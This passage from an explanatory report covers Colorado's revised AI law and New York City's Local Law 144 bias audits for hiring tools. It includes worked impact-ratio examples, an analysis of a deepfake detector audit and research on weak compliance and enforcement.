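- explain the decision and the tool's part in it within 30 days, if the decision materially reduces someone's pay
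- on request, tell the employee how to correct wrong personal data, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable
- keep records for three years

An employee can't demand a correction to the score itself. But if the tool scored one employee on another's calls, the insurer probably has to correct that as a factual error. The reviewer needs training, the authority to overturn the decision and access to the main evidence, which here is the call. The insurer has to provide this review only when a decision goes against an employee and the employee asks for one, so it takes much less work than checking all 9,700 flags a month.

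The vendor must describe the tool's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data, and notify the insurer of material updates within a reasonable time. That notice could come after the update, so the insurer should still negotiate for advance notice. The company that sells the hiring tool would also be a developer under the Colorado law. Its model supplier generally would not be one if the company's changes gave the model a new intended use.

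The law also voids contract terms that shield a developer or deployer from liability for its own discriminatory use of these tools. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. Robinson and Leong's advice to divide responsibilities clearly in these contracts still applies, but a Colorado employer can't use them to pass its own liability for discrimination to the vendor.

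Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general considers fixable, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the first year. In a cover letter to draft rules in October 2026, the attorney general's department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the statement is not binding and does not define those terms. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

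California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that they treat human review differently from Colorado's law. A tool falls outside California's rules if a person who understands its output reviews that output with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law can still cover the tool if its output affected that person's decision. Colorado's law also has no minimum company size.

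### What this does to Leong's advice

Leong does not appear to have published anything on the new Colorado law. According to ZwillGen's *Colorado AI Act* page, her colleagues Andrew Eichen and Alexei Klestoff wrote the firm's June 2026 post on the law.

The new law doesn't mention NIST, so following the framework no longer gives a company a statutory defense in Colorado, as it still can in Texas. This removes one reason to follow the framework, but Leong and Kumarasamy's business argument didn't depend on that defense, and Colorado has kept the older laws they pointed to. Developers and deployers can both be liable under the state's anti-discrimination law, and a court will divide the fault between them. A company with good test results should find it easier to argue that someone else was mostly at fault, although no court has yet applied the new provision.

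The changes favored companies that waited. A company that ignored the 2024 Colorado act never had to comply with it, and one that put off meeting the EU's duties for hiring tools gained sixteen months. A company that paid for impact assessments only to satisfy Colorado spent money on work the state no longer requires.

In January 2025, Leong said that a company that knows its own systems can adapt to each new law. That is partly true in Colorado. An inventory shows which tools influence decisions about people there, and version records, lists of known limitations and trained reviewers are useful under the new law. But the law does not require bias tests, so a company that runs them in Colorado needs another reason to do so.

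## Auditing a system for bias, and New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires bias tests for software that screens people for jobs and promotions. In *Audits of AI Systems*, a set of slides from May 2023, Leong and Tatiana Rice called the city's Local Law 144 the first formal "AI audit" law. Rice was then senior policy counsel at the Future of Privacy Forum, where Leong used to work.

In their account, an audit is an official check on whether someone is following a policy, regulation or law. Independent auditors carry it out against an agreed standard and report the results to whoever needs them, such as a regulator or the public. The insurer's tests of its call scorer weren't an audit in this sense, because the insurer set its own limits and had its own data scientists run the tests.

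Leong and Rice end by asking what standard auditors should follow and who audits the auditors. They answer the first question only with "legal and industry standards" and don't answer the second.

### What the law requires

An employer may use a screening tool in the city only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates 10 business days before using the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department has enforced the law since July 2023. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

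The auditor compares people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Age and disability are not part of the audit. For a tool that selects people, the main result is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women:

men's selection rate = 120 / 400 = 0.30
women's selection rate = 66 / 300 = 0.22
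impact ratio = 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73

Under the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 specifies how to calculate the ratio but not what ratio is acceptable, so the city has answered only half of Leong and Rice's question about standards. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.73 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

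The ratio doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance. Leong and Rice also recommend a test of statistical significance. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap this large among these 700 applicants about 2% of the time, which is below the usual cut-off of 5%. With half as many applicants (60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women), the ratio would still be 0.73, but chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

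A very large employer can have the opposite problem, where its tool passes the four-fifths rule despite a gap that is almost certainly not due to chance. For example, if the tool selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.83, which passes. Leong and Rice prefer these traditional measures to newer, more complicated ones, and advise companies to match them to existing law.

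### The deepfake detector

Leong and Rice's worked example is an audit of FakeFinder, a set of models that score videos to identify deepfakes (videos faked with AI). The auditors compared East Asian, Black and South Asian faces with White faces, and women with men. They treated an impact ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable and one between 0.9 and 1.11 as ideal. Each upper limit is the reciprocal of the lower one (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), so it doesn't matter which group is in the numerator. They applied the same limits to accuracy and error rates.

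East Asian faces had an almost perfect impact ratio of 1.004, but the detector wrongly flagged real videos of them 6.4 times as often as real videos of White faces. Black faces had an acceptable ratio of 0.821, yet the detector missed their deepfakes 3.5 times as often. South Asian faces had the only unacceptable ratio, 0.694, although the detector made no mistakes on them.

According to the slides, that last ratio means that for every 1,000 deepfakes with White faces it detects, the detector would catch 694 with South Asian faces. This seems inconsistent with the slides' error table, in which the detector caught South Asian deepfakes about 2% more often.

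The slides don't give the underlying rates, but the ratios imply them. Call the share of White deepfakes that the detector caught *t*. It caught 0.951*t* of the Black deepfakes and missed 3.488(1 − *t*) of them. Those two shares must add up to 1, so *t* is about 0.98. Similar arithmetic, using the accuracy ratios as well, gives approximate values for the rest:

| Faces | Impact ratio | Deepfakes missed | Real videos wrongly flagged | Share of videos that were fake |
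|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 81% |
| East Asian | 1.004 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 80% |
| Black | 0.821 | 6.7% | 0% | 70% |
| South Asian | 0.694 | 0% | 0% | 55% |

The last column probably explains the odd result. The impact ratio seems to count every video that the detector flagged, and the South Asian sample contained fewer fakes. The detector flagged about 55% of the South Asian videos and 80% of the White ones, which gives a ratio of about 0.69.

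The estimated error rate of 0.5% for White faces could mean one mistake in 200 real videos, in which case a second mistake would have halved the ratio of 6.4. The slides don't include the number of videos the auditors used. The false positive ratio for women and men came out as a spreadsheet error because the detector hadn't wrongly flagged any real videos of men, so the calculation divided by zero. An auditor should report the rates and the counts as well as the ratios.

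The significance tests would also have missed the main problem. Leong and Rice used t-tests, which compare average scores. Deepfakes of Black faces scored 0.926 on average and those of White faces 0.948, a gap that fell just short of significance (p = 0.067, against a cut-off of 0.05). The tests found significant differences for East Asian and South Asian faces, but in those cases the detector had correctly given the deepfakes higher scores.

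Leong and Rice conclude from the error rates that deepfake detectors discriminate. They warn that attackers can exploit this bias. For example, someone faking a video of a Black politician would have a better chance of getting it past this detector.

Local Law 144 requires only the impact ratios, so a compliant audit can miss unequal errors. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, half of each group are qualified, and a tool selects 40 men and 40 women. The impact ratio is 1 because the selection rates are equal. But if 38 of the selected men and only 25 of the selected women are qualified, the tool has rejected about a quarter of the qualified men and half of the qualified women.

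The city had a practical reason to require only impact ratios. An auditor can check whether a video is fake, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Impact ratios can be calculated from the tool's decisions, without that information. An employer that wants to know more could ask experienced recruiters to rate a sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores, as the insurer's supervisors did with calls.

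Local Law 144 would require that insurer to get an audit if it used its call scores as the main basis for promotions in New York City. The auditor would compare scores by race and sex. The audit wouldn't reveal that employees at the second office got 2.5 times as many undeserved flags, unless the racial or sex makeup of the two offices differed.

### Which tools count

Leong and Rice listed three points of contention in the law: its definitions, the data it requires, and the relationship between vendors and employers. Later studies found serious problems with all three.

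The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two New York employers might buy the same tool for ranking applicants. One interviews the top 20, so it needs an audit. The other says it doesn't need one because its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than work experience. An applicant can't tell whether that is true.

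In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers might not have had a tool that the law covered, so the researchers did not conclude that those employers were breaking the law, and called the situation "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

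These figures date from the law's first months, and the sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent at most half an hour on each employer and didn't apply for jobs, so they could have missed notices that employers send to applicants directly. In a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found more audits, collecting 44 reports that covered 116 audits and were published up to November 2024. They still found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

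Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and blamed industry lobbying for narrowing the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. The city left employers to decide whether the law applies to them, and they have an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't.

### What goes into an audit

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits they analyzed included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That may understate the problem, because 83% of them lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most applicants.

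The researchers calculated how much this could matter. Suppose that in the example of 400 men and 300 women, another 200 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 66 / 500 and the impact ratio 0.44. If the tool selected all 200 instead, the ratio would be 1.77. In the audits with enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

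If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, and the law sets few limits on what that data can be. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it could not show whether the tool being audited was biased.

For tools that score people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, though few employers use the median as their cutoff for hiring. If 260 of 500 men and 240 of 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 50 and 35 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

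Combining jobs can also hide a gap. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants for warehouse work, and 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White applicants for engineering. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the White selection rate is 0.89 for the two jobs combined, but 0.5 for engineering. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the jobs covered by 62% of the audits in their sample.

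### Vendors, employers and auditors

The employer is responsible for getting the audit, but the vendor usually runs the model and holds much of the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that both vendors and employers were reluctant to share data. This is a good reason to negotiate the audit and testing rights that Robinson and Leong recommend for AI contracts.

The city lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps small employers, but an employer can publish an audit with little or no data on its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that four companies using the same vendor had probably published results from the same analysis. An employer that sets a higher cut-off score than the others learns very little about its own hiring from a pooled audit.

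Under the law, an independent auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the client still pays for the audit. Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' sample marked tools as having "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything. Leong's question about who audits the auditors also applies to Leong's own division.

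Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider a city fine less risky than giving evidence to someone who might sue.

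### Enforcement

That calculation has been safe so far. In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this work, and had received few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

The complaint system may be one reason. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff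 reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised to track complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and get technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

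The city does not appear to have changed the audit rules in 2026. In July, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still listed the version that took effect in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit duties.

The department itself has changed more. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. An employer that decided in 2023 that its tool was exempt should recheck that decision.

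Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires notices instead of bias audits. Connecticut courts may consider a company's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it. Neither state requires an audit, but employers in both have a reason to look for unequal errors as well as low impact ratios.
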